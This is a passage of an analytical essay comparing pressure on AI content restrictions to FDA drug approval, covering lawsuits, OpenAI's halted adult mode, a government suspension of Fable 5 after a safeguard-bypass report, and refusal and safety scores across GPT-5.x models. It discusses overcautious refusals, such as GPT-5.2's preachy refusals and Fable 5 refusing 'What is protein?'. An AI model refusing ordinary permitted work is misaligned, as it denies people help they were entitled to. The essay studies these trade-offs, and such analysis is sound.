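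According to Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, the press publicised accidents with new drugs while the victims of delayed approval were "largely anonymous", and critics said that this pushed the FDA towards overregulation. Gieringer also pointed out that if a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year would lead to roughly 1,000 preventable deaths.

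Gieringer wanted patients to be free to choose unapproved drugs, but he acknowledged serious criticisms of Peltzman's estimate. The decline in new drugs began some months before the law took effect, and a similar decline occurred in other countries. Drug companies may have become more cautious on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman also measured the value of drugs by what people spent on them, although worthless medicines have often sold well.

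In Peltzman's comparison, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, so a decline common to both countries can't explain the whole change. According to Gieringer, economists generally agreed that regulation had held back new drugs to some extent. The case that the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs is therefore fairly strong, but the estimate of how much consumers lost is much less certain.

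The pressure on the FDA later changed direction. After Congress held hearings on the delays in 1979, the agency created a faster route for important drugs, and their approval times fell by as much as 40%. In 1982 the arthritis drug Oraflex, which had used the faster route, was taken off the market after it proved toxic to 61 British and 11 American patients. Critics called for stricter regulation, while some patients said nothing else had helped them as much.

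By 2006 Senator Chuck Grassley was complaining of "constant pressure to approve drugs" within deadlines, in the Senate Finance Committee's *Andrew C. Von Eschenbach, M.D. Confirmation Questions for the Record*. Those deadlines came from a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the FDA, surveyed the agency's medical officers and found that 34 felt more pressure to approve drugs than before 1995. Of those who compared standards, 17 called the current ones lower, 13 about the same and 6 higher. The officers who replied may not be typical. Still, patients who lacked a drug had not become much easier to identify, so the change in the FDA's funding and deadlines may have outweighed the asymmetry.

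### Who sees each outcome

The drug case shows that when some victims are invisible, pressure can favour either stricter or looser rules, depending on which people can tell that they have lost something. A model can answer or refuse a request, and the request can be harmful or harmless, so there are four outcomes.

| Request and response | Who sees it at once | Who may never know |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | The person who asked, who may have reason to keep quiet | The victim, who may not connect the injury with a model |
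| Harmful, refused | The person who asked, and the company as one more blocked request | The people whom the refusal protected |
| Harmless, answered | The user, who may return or rate the answer highly | Others who benefit from the user's work |
| Harmless, refused | The user, who can complain or leave | Others who would have benefited from the user's work |

Chatbot users usually know within seconds that a request has been refused, whereas most patients who needed a rejected drug never hear about the rejection. This is the main reason to expect more demand for looser rules in AI than in drug approval.

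But the user sees only part of the harm that refusals cause. If a filter delays a biologist's work on a treatment by six months, she notices the refusals, but the patients who would have recovered sooner never hear of them and are as anonymous as the patients in Gieringer's argument. Complaints to an AI company may therefore understate the harm from its refusals as well as the harm from its answers.

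Decisions about releasing a model resemble drug approval more closely than decisions about filters do. If a company holds back a new model for three months, the people who would have used it don't receive a refusal, and most don't know what they are missing. The loss is much more visible when a company withdraws a model, because users already know what it is worth to them. The patients who defended Oraflex and the users who campaigned for GPT-4o's return were in this position.

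Complaints also don't show whether a refusal was right. A fraudster and a novelist can both give a thumbs-down when the model refuses their requests, and the fraudster can claim to be a novelist.

### Cases where the victim is visible

AI restrictions most resemble drug approval when a particular person is harmed and the conversation survives. A family that finds a dead relative's exchanges with a chatbot can show a journalist or a court what the model wrote, although the text can't prove that the model caused the death. OpenAI reported that a court had brought together several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT in a single California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more.

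In such cases, the visibility of the harm favours tightening the restrictions and may lead a company to tighten them too much. Suppose a stricter rule makes a chatbot answer every mention of suicide with a telephone number, and someone who would have benefited from a longer conversation stops writing. If that person later dies, the record shows that the model followed the rule. Nobody can tell whether a different answer would have helped, so the company faces less blame for excessive caution than for a dangerous reply.

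The fifth premise is much stronger where nobody can trace the harm. Suppose the invented company from the beginning replaces its broad filter with the narrow one, which lets through 15 more harmful requests per million and 18,000 more harmless ones. Suppose also that one harmful answer in five leads to an injury, and that somebody traces one injury in twenty back to the model. Over five million requests, the change causes 15 more injuries. On average, fewer than one of these is traced to the model, while 90,000 fewer users are wrongly refused. In the company's records, the change would look like a great improvement with almost no added harm, however serious the injuries were.

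Fraud fits this description well, especially if the criminal divides the task between several companies' models, so that no single conversation looks dangerous.

Slow effects on many people are also hard to see because the people harmed can't tell whether they would have been harmed anyway. Suppose that 40 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 5%, would suffer some form of distress anyway, and that a more flattering version raises the share to 5.2%. Another 1.6 million people would then be in distress, but a saved conversation wouldn't show whether any particular person was one of them. Only a large enough A/B test that measured distress could reveal the increase.

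An event that has never occurred leaves even less evidence. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each month that someone uses a model to cause an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a month, yet there is a 97.6% chance that two years would pass without such an epidemic. A regulator can withdraw a drug after the first accidents, as happened with Oraflex, but the first epidemic of this kind could be the catastrophe that the restriction was meant to prevent. Supporters of the restriction therefore have to rely on tests and expert judgement, which are easier to dispute than recorded deaths.

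Companies nevertheless sometimes restrict their models because of harms that nobody has suffered, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter. Healy and Malhotra point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government invested heavily in airport security, a form of prevention that travellers can see. A danger that people can easily imagine may therefore create demand for restrictions even when the prevented harm is invisible. The premise fits familiar, scattered harms such as fraud better than spectacular ones.

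### What companies can measure

A company can make some harms more visible by searching its users' conversations for signs of them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also found potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages, and explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of 0.15% of users. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

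Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* put the number of people with suicidal indicators at about 1.2 million. It described the roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania as turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. OpenAI had not claimed that they were seeking such help, and someone can show signs of mania while asking about a business plan.

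Such estimates depend heavily on the accuracy of the system that searches the conversations. OpenAI said it had to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. Its announcement doesn't give the error rates, but an invented example shows how much they matter. Suppose the system flags 0.07% of users and catches 80% of real cases. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, the true share is about 0.05%. If it wrongly flags 0.06%, the true share is only about 0.013%, a quarter as large.

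OpenAI's figures probably also miss some cases. OpenAI has acknowledged that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages, and some people in a crisis never mention it to a chatbot. OpenAI also warned that its figures "may change materially" as its methods and users change, and that future measurements may not be comparable. If the 0.07% fell to 0.05% next year, the cause could be a safer ChatGPT or a change in OpenAI's definition.

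The percentages also have no baseline, because OpenAI published no comparable figure for people who don't use ChatGPT. Psychosis and mania existed before chatbots, so without that comparison the estimates can't show whether the product causes distress, relieves it or attracts people who already suffer from it.

Measuring the model's answers is easier than measuring what happens to users. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory answers in difficult mental-health conversations by an estimated 65% in actual use. On a deliberately hard test, the share of answers that met its standards rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by about 89%. Clinicians who reviewed answers found 39% fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o, but this comparison was with an older model, and the clinicians agreed in only 71–77% of cases. All these results suggest that answers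 improved, but the size of the gain depends on the method, and none of them shows how many people avoided harm.

Even an improvement of this kind may go unnoticed by the people it protects. OpenAI later tested what it calls safety summaries, part of its work on recognising risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers produced with and without the summaries. This is reassuring for a company that fears losing users over a safeguard, but it also means that users' preferences would give the company no reason to keep it.

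A company that loosens a filter against misuse could keep the old one running without letting it block anything. Reviewers could then sample the requests the old filter would have blocked and estimate how many harmful ones the model now answers. This would show whether the new filter was more accurate or merely looser. It still wouldn't show what people did with the answers, and outsiders would learn the result only if the company chose to publish it or a public incident-reporting system required it to.

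## Pressures that make restrictions tighter

The argument that pressure favours loosening depends on blocked users demanding looser restrictions more forcefully than anyone demands tighter ones. Since 2025, several groups have pushed for tighter restrictions. Bereaved families and the state of Florida have sued OpenAI, and in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of a US government order. Within OpenAI, employees, advisers and investors objected to a plan to loosen restrictions, and the company halted it.

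These groups have more at stake than an ordinary member of the public, and most of them can see things that the public can't.

| Who applies the pressure | What they have at stake | What they can see | How they apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereaved families and their lawyers | A great deal, once the harm has happened | The saved conversation | Lawsuits |
| Prosecutors and regulators | Their duties and their standing with voters | Complaints, and records they can demand | Lawsuits, orders, new laws |
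| Journalists | A story | A named victim, or an absurd refusal | Publicity |
| Employees | Their careers, and often shares in the company | Test results and plans | Objecting, leaking, resigning |
| Advisers | Their professional reputation | Whatever the company shows them | Advice |
| Investors | Their money | Lawsuits, scandals and revenue | Questions and conditions for funding |
| Business customers | Their reputation with their own customers | Bad answers in their own products | Cancelling contracts |

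Each of them has a reason to act that Olson's unorganised millions lack, so the first premise doesn't apply to them. The fifth premise still applies to some. Families can act on a harm that has happened but not on one that a restriction prevented, and journalists rarely have a story without a victim. Employees and advisers can object before any harm happens. Investors and business customers mostly consider how a restriction affects them financially, so they defend it only while loosening it looks unprofitable.

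### Lawsuits over deaths

Adam Raine took his own life in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. According to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, they also claim that OpenAI "intentionally" weakened its self-harm safeguards before he died. If that is true, the case illustrates both the loosening that the argument predicts and the pressure against it.

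American lawyers in such cases usually take a share of any damages instead of charging a fee, so families can sue without much money and lawyers have a financial reason to find more of them. Neither has to persuade other people to contribute.

One lawsuit can outweigh many complaints. In the earlier example, the broad filter blocks 18,000 more harmless requests per million than the narrow one and prevents three injuries. Suppose each wrongful block costs the company $1 in lost business, and each injury traced to the model costs it $10 million in damages and legal fees. The extra blocks then cost the company $18,000. The three injuries would cost it $1.5 million on average if people traced one in 20 of them to the model, but only $1,500 if they traced one in 20,000. The broad filter therefore saves the company money in the first case and loses it money in the second, although it prevents three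 injuries in both.

Deaths after long conversations with a chatbot are probably closer to the first case, because there is a record of the messages. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a user's death. It listed them among the top risks to its business in a financial document for investors.

OpenAI also tightened its restrictions shortly after the Raines sued. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls and limited graphic content, romantic and sexual role-play, dangerous viral challenges and "extreme beauty ideals" on teenagers' accounts. It announced the changes before a US Senate committee held a hearing on the harms of AI. TRT Haber's *ChatGPT, ebeveyn denetimlerini devreye aldı* reports that OpenAI said the steps followed pressure over child safety. But the changes came five months after Adam's death, whereas a blocked user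 can complain within seconds.

Journalists increase the effect of a lawsuit by showing who was harmed. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, show signs of suicidal planning, but that figure doesn't identify anyone whose story a reporter could tell. Adam Raine's name still appeared in coverage of OpenAI's other decisions nearly a year after he died. Publicity can also favour loosening, because a reporter can illustrate a ridiculous refusal just as easily with a screenshot, as happened when Fable 5 balked at "What is protein?".

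### States and lawmakers

A state attorney general can sue on behalf of people who don't know that a model affected them, whereas a private lawsuit needs a plaintiff who knows what happened. This makes the office an answer to Olson's problem. An attorney general's job is to represent the whole public, and doing so can win votes.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 and sued the company and its CEO, Sam Altman, on 1 June. According to the Associated Press's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while concealing serious risks. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists ten counts, including unfair trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. Florida blames the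 harms on OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", an accusation that makes the same claim as the fourth premise.

Uthmeier's two main examples were Adam Raine's death and a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University in which the accused gunman had allegedly used ChatGPT. The case could instead have relied on harms that no individual would notice. But a prosecutor has to convince a judge or jury, and perhaps voters, that someone was hurt, so even an official who represents everyone tends to choose cases with visible victims.

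Other states have focused on young people. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general signed a letter urging large technology companies to add safeguards to their chatbots for children and vulnerable people. OpenAI then published stricter rules for how its models should treat users under 18, according to PSM7's *OpenAI додає нові правила безпеки для підлітків у ChatGPT*. The models must avoid immersive romantic role-play with teenagers, even if it isn't graphic, and must not help them hide dangerous behaviour from their parents. The rules still apply when a teenager presents the request as fictional, historical or educational. Some of those requests are genuine, such as for a school play or a history essay, so OpenAI has accepted that its models will refuse more harmless requests from teenagers in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

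A law can also remove a company's fear of losing users to rivals, because it binds them too. California's legislature passed one of the first such laws. It requires chatbots that talk to minors to remind them they are not talking to a person and to direct those with suicidal thoughts to emergency services. A teenager who dislikes the reminders will also get them from any other chatbot that obeys the law.

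### The adult version of ChatGPT

The best-documented loosening that these groups have stopped is OpenAI's plan to allow erotica. On a podcast in August 2025, Altman had said he was proud that the company resisted easy ways to "juice growth", such as adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, though he added that "sometimes we do get tempted".

On 14 October Altman announced on X that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* quotes his explanation. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He said OpenAI had since mitigated the serious problems and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". ChatGPT would be able to act more like a friend if a user wanted, and from December it would allow "even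 more, like erotica for verified adults".

Altman denied that OpenAI was "usage-maxxing", but Axios noted that the change could help OpenAI sell subscriptions, and that Elon Musk's Grok, the most permissive of the large companies' chatbots, already offered companions for sexual role-play. OpenAI had worked on the safety improvements with more than 170 mental-health experts, so they were not just an excuse. But it published its results 13 days after Altman's post, so outsiders could not check whether the problems were under control when he announced the loosening.

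Altman's announcement also divided users by age. In a blog post on 16 September he had said that ChatGPT should not flirt with teenagers but that adults should have more freedom. Such a division lets a company satisfy both sides by tightening restrictions for minors, whom parents, senators and prosecutors are defending, and loosening them for adults, who complain about being treated like children. This works only if the company can tell minors from adults.

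The plan immediately drew outside criticism. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, objected, and the businessman Mark Cuban predicted that parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT because OpenAI could not reliably keep minors out. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman defended the plan and compared it to R-rated films. At about the same time, Senator Josh Hawley was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors.

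OpenAI first postponed the adult version, known as adult mode, from December to the first quarter of 2026. On 25 March 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had halted it indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan for an "Adult Mode", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. One member warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Advisers can warn of such a danger before anyone is hurt, but they can't make a company act on the warning. OpenAI kept developing the feature after the board objected, and halted it only after investors and employees had objected too.

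Some employees asked how a chatbot for erotica fitted OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Engineers also found the restriction hard to remove selectively. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when the engineers trained them on data that included it, the models' output included scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. This difficulty helped keep the restriction in place, whether or not anybody wanted to keep it.

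Investors may have decided whether OpenAI would release an erotic version of ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that some of them asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". This objection depends on the size of the reward. Suppose the product would earn $100 million a year and carry a 5% annual chance of a scandal costing $3 billion. The expected loss of $150 million a year exceeds the gain, so investors should oppose it. If it would earn $200 million a year at the same risk, they should support it. The Next Web adds that OpenAI was trying to win business customers, who might not want to buy from a company known for explicit content.

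The system for separating minors from adults also failed in testing. According to The Decoder, it mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. With 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million minors, although many of them would never ask for erotica. (The Next Web, summarising the same Financial Times report, gives an error rate of about 10% and applies it to users generally.) A company can reduce this error by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but then more adults have to prove their age. Suppose that reducing the error rate for minors from 12% to 2% meant misclassifying another 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million adult users. Keeping 10 million more minors out of the adult version would then require 35 million more adults to verify their age to use it.

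It is hard to say which objection mattered most, because they all supported the same decision. OpenAI also shut down its video app Sora that week and was turning from consumer experiments towards tools for businesses, so it might have dropped the adult version anyway. The halt kept the ban on erotica in place but did not reverse the other changes Altman had announced in October, such as a friendlier manner. Those changes had attracted much less opposition.

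### The order that suspended Fable 5

Governments can stop a company from selling a model altogether. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both after learning of a report that described a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

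The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the stricter filter, which sends more harmless coding requests to a weaker model. The programmers affected had not made the report, and most had presumably never tried to get round a safeguard.

The fifth premise applies to a bereaved family but not to a security agency. Once a tester shows that a filter fails, officials who guard against attacks can act before there is a victim and without proving how likely an attack is.

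According to Anthropic, the danger was slight. It tested weaker models, including some of its competitors', and found that they could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. It considers the bypassed behaviour part of the safety margin. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. However, researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they called both extremely strong. If Anthropic is right, the order made the filter stricter but did little to improve safety.

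A company in this position may still be wise to tighten its restrictions. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about 5% of a year. Suppose a stricter filter costs Anthropic 0.5% of the model's annual revenue because some programmers leave. The filter pays for itself if it lowers the chance of another such suspension that year by about ten percentage points, even if it prevents no attack. If Anthropic followed this reasoning, it would also block harmless requests that officials find alarming and give less attention to harmful ones that they overlook.

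Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating bypasses. The draft scale rates bypasses by how much ability they give an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks they work for, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find the technique. Such a scale could help officials match their pressure to the severity of a bypass, so that they respond urgently to a serious one without suspending a model over a minor one. Companies could also use it to play down bypasses if they did the scoring themselves.

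### OpenAI's limits on weapons information

Shootings put a different kind of pressure on OpenAI, because many of the victims had never used ChatGPT. Under the first premise, such people are silent, but that changed when investigators or journalists found the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT.

In 2026 Altman publicly apologised for OpenAI's failure to alert the police to alarming chats connected with a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* mentions a "barrage" of lawsuits over the company's failure to report a school shooter. On 28 April OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes how it trains ChatGPT to distinguish curiosity about violence from a threat. Florida sued OpenAI five weeks later.

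*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes new limits that OpenAI announced on 30 October and said would take effect over the following weeks. ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse, even if a question looks harmless and nothing suggests violent intent. It will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, and won't reconstruct how an attacker obtained weapons. It will also be able to end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly.

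The rule on past attacks applies "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", even to details available elsewhere online. Criminologists can't get an exemption by proving their profession, as biologists can when they apply for access to Mythos. The rule probably keeps little information from a determined attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* quotes another purpose, to avoid comparisons that "could amplify an attacker's notoriety". Such a rule can do some good without keeping anything secret, but it would be very hard to show that it had prevented a copycat attack.

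Commentators have mostly attributed the limits to outside pressure. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* calls them OpenAI's response to American lawsuits and to Common Sense Media, and the Polish technology site CHIP suspects that the company was protecting itself legally. OpenAI's stated reason is to prevent violence. The lawsuits fit both the timing and the subject of the limits, while Common Sense Media's criticism fits only the timing. On 7 October, its Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" after trying more than 4,000 prompts, but one of its main complaints was that parents received no alert when testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, which a limit on questions about weapons does not address. OpenAI did say it was working on another parental alert, for teenagers whose accounts it suspends over repeated talk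 of violence, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

Gun owners were complaining about ChatGPT even before this announcement. Williams reports in *ChatGPT launches new anti-gun AI policies* that in October 2026 ChatGPT refused to help Gennifer Hesseling, who runs the marketing for her family's gun shop in Ohio, promote some gold-plated pistols. It had written advertisements for the shop for more than a year. Williams connects the refusal with Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group that had published recommendations for AI companies on 28 September. OpenAI's rules for products in its shopping feature, which exclude firearms, are marked as updated on 29 September.

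The connection is weak. The shopping rules cover product listings, not advertisements that a shop writes with ChatGPT's help, and the date doesn't show what OpenAI changed. Its general usage policy had ruled out help with the "procurement" of weapons since October 2025. Much of the article consists of ChatGPT's answers about its own rules. A model may invent such answers, and ChatGPT withdrew one of them during the interview. A columnist for the conservative site Townhall who tried similar requests got recommendations for a gun silencer "without hesitation".

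The same columnist feared that OpenAI would respond to lawsuits by refusing even lawful questions about guns. The limits announced ten days later partly did this for teenagers, but left adults free to ask about buying or owning a gun. Gun owners are well organised and feel the restriction directly, so by this argument they should be heard. But they face organised opponents here, so the contest is closer to the interest-group box in Wilson's table than to the one in which a small group that bears the burden faces a silent public. The teenagers who lose harmless answers about locks or hunting have no comparable organisation.

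### Restrictions that nobody defends

In each of these cases, someone could point to a particular failure and make the company face consequences for it. Parents and prosecutors could cite the AI's conversations with minors, families could cite a relative's death, and officials could cite a report about a safeguard. The adult version of ChatGPT had not yet harmed anyone, but its critics could cite an error rate for minors and eight existing lawsuits over deaths.

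Restrictions on biology often lack such a defender, although the danger could be greater. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says that some users received instructions that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Employees kept finding such answers after models were released. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, because that would block health researchers. Researchers could complain about refusals, but there was no victim to complain about the dangerous answers. OpenAI suspended the accounts of the users who had asked for the instructions but didn't report them to the authorities, which the law didn't require it to do. In the third quarter of 2026, by contrast, it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement, a figure it published alongside its plans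 for preventing violence. It may have become more willing to report users in general, but by then it had also been sued over a shooter it failed to report.

OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, also began with the subjects of the lawsuits, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI said it might try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity "in the future". National-security officials could demand tighter restrictions in biology, as they did in cybersecurity, but they would need a test result or a leak to act on.

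Fraud has many victims, but no one reliably pushes for tighter restrictions on their behalf. A bank that reimburses its customers loses enough money to have a strong interest in stricter filters. Before it could ask for them, though, it would have to learn that a model wrote the fraudulent messages and then find out whose model it was.

Adults who become too attached to a chatbot are in an even weaker position. OpenAI's advisers raised this danger when they opposed the adult version, but the objection backed by a figure was about minors. If OpenAI learns to recognise minors almost perfectly, that objection disappears. The adults at risk would then depend for protection on the advisers, whose unanimous opposition had not been enough to stop the project, and on investors, who might change their minds if the product looked likely to earn more.

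## Whether loosening is more likely than tightening

Whether small, frequent loosenings lower the overall level of restriction depends on how often large tightenings interrupt them and how long those last.

### A model of drift and shock

Suppose a number measures how strict a company is, and higher means stricter. Each month the company loosens by 1 unit in response to everyday complaints, which is the drift. Each month there is also a 10% chance of a shock, such as a scandal or a government order, that makes it tighten by 10 units. The expected change in a month is

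0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0

The company loosens its restrictions 12 times a year and tightens them 1.2 times on average. Loosening is ten times as frequent, but the expected level of restriction doesn't change.

Someone who watched this company for a year would still probably see its restrictions loosen. The chance of a year without a shock is 0.9¹², or 28%, and the level then falls by 12 units. The chance of exactly one shock is 38%, and the level then falls by 2. So the level falls in about two years out of three. In the remaining years, which have two or more shocks, it rises by enough to offset those falls on average.

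Small changes in the numbers produce a trend in either direction.

| Monthly loosening | Monthly chance of a shock | Tightening per shock | Loosenings per tightening | Expected change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 10 | 20 | −6 |
| 1 | 15% | 10 | about 7 | +6 |
| 1 | 10% | 15 | 10 | +6 |
| 2 | 10% | 10 | 10 | −12 |

In three of these rows, the company loosens restrictions ten times as often as it tightens them, but the level stays the same in one row, rises in another and falls in the third.

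A tightening may also fade once the public loses interest. If the company eventually undoes half of each tightening, a shock adds only 5 lasting units, and the level falls by 6 units a year in the long run. If it undoes all of each tightening, the long-run fall is 12 units a year, the same as without shocks. The fall can be slow at first. If a tenth of what remains of past tightenings disappears each month, the expected level is down only about 5 units after one year but 50 units after five.

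A filter that blocks fewer requests should cause fewer complaints, but all these versions assume that the company loosens just as fast when its rules are already lax. Suppose instead that the level of restriction is zero when the filter blocks no harmless requests, and that the company removes 10% of the current level each month. At a level of 10 it loosens by 1 unit a month, which matches the expected tightening, so the level tends to return to 10. Loosenings still greatly outnumber tightenings, but restrictions don't decline in the long run. Whether the steady drift or this self-limiting one is more realistic depends on how much complaints fall as the company loosens the filter.

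### GPT-5.3 Instant

In March 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model in response to complaints. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), users had found that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, refused some questions it could have answered safely and sounded "overly cautious or preachy". OpenAI said the new model "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals". In one example, a user asked for help calculating trajectories for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 explained at length that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target before offering the physics, while GPT-5.3 asked about the bow and arrow and started calculating.

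Few people would object to that change, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model also got worse at following some of the company's rules. OpenAI tested it on difficult conversations drawn from real use and measured the share of answers that didn't break its content rules. GPT-5.3 did worse than both of its predecessors on sexual content, and worse than GPT-5.2 on self-harm. It also scored lower on graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour (help with violent crime), but OpenAI said these declines had low statistical significance, meaning they could easily be due to chance.

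Two months later OpenAI tested both models again for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which makes it possible to see which differences lasted.

| Answers that broke no rule | GPT-5.2, March | GPT-5.3, March | GPT-5.2, May | GPT-5.3, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.6% | 86.6% | 94.0% | 85.7% |
| Self-harm | 92.3% | 89.5% | 93.6% | 88.4% |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.5% | 92.6% | 95.9% | 92.5% |
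| Graphic violence | 85.2% | 78.1% | 76.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 83.2% | 92.1% | 94.7% | 92.7% |

The declines on sexual content and self-harm appeared both times, so they are probably real. The decline on violent illicit behaviour also reappeared, despite its low significance in March. The result for graphic violence reversed, and GPT-5.3's large gain on non-violent illicit behaviour became a small loss. Anyone relying on the March scores alone would have been wrong about these last two of the five categories.

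OpenAI had also looked at safety in live tests with users, and saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. The live result matters because OpenAI chose the conversations in its other test for their difficulty, so that test doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. But a live test can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose 0.15% of users discuss suicidal plans, and the old model gives one in a hundred of them an undesirable answer. OpenAI would then need about 9 million people in each group to detect a 36% rise in failures, which is how much self-harm failures rose on the March test (from 7.7% to 10.5% of answers). The system card doesn't give the size of the live test.

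For sexual content, OpenAI relies partly on a separate safeguard in ChatGPT that these tests do not cover, so although the model itself probably became looser, ChatGPT as a whole may not have. OpenAI also does not seem to have wanted this loosening. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the model did not support adult content, and three weeks later the company halted its plan for an adult version of ChatGPT.

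The self-harm scores seem to have improved and then partly fallen back. In the March tests, GPT-5.1 scored 87.4%, GPT-5.2 scored 4.9 points higher, and GPT-5.3 lost 2.8 of those points. In the May tests, GPT-5.2 gained 10 points and GPT-5.3 lost 5.2. Both times, GPT-5.3, which OpenAI released in response to complaints about refusals, lost a little over half of the improvement. This doesn't show that reducing refusals caused the loss, because OpenAI changed other things in the same update.

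Outsiders could have tested whether GPT-5.3's restrictions were more accurate than GPT-5.2's or just looser. They could have sent both models harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, using ChatGPT itself so that every safeguard was active. Clinicians would have had to judge the answers about self-harm, since a sympathetic conversation can be safer than a refusal. OpenAI kept GPT-5.2 available in ChatGPT until 3 June, which left three months for the comparison.

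### From March to August on one test

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives results for successive ChatGPT models on one set of tests. These results are easier to compare than scores from different system cards, because OpenAI changes its tests and rules over time.

| Answers that broke no rule | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5, May update | GPT-5.5, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
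| Sexual content | 88.8% | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Self-harm | 84.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Gore | 81.2% | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 93.4% | 95.7% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Three of the four changes loosened the restriction on sexual content. But the May update tightened it by 15.3 points, more than the three loosenings combined, so the August model was 2.6 points stricter than the March one. This matches the pattern of drift and shock, including some fading after the shock. However, four changes are too few to show that the pattern will continue, and OpenAI's figures don't indicate whether an outside event prompted the May update.

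By contrast, the scores for non-violent illicit behaviour rose with every version, and those for self-harm rose sharply in June and then stayed about the same. Across all eight categories that OpenAI tested, the four changes of version produced 15 rises, 14 falls and 3 cases of no change. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. But if small loosenings were much more common than tightenings in every category, falls should have clearly outnumbered rises.

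A model's score can fall without the model becoming looser. When the reasoning version of GPT-5.5 scored lower on hate, OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

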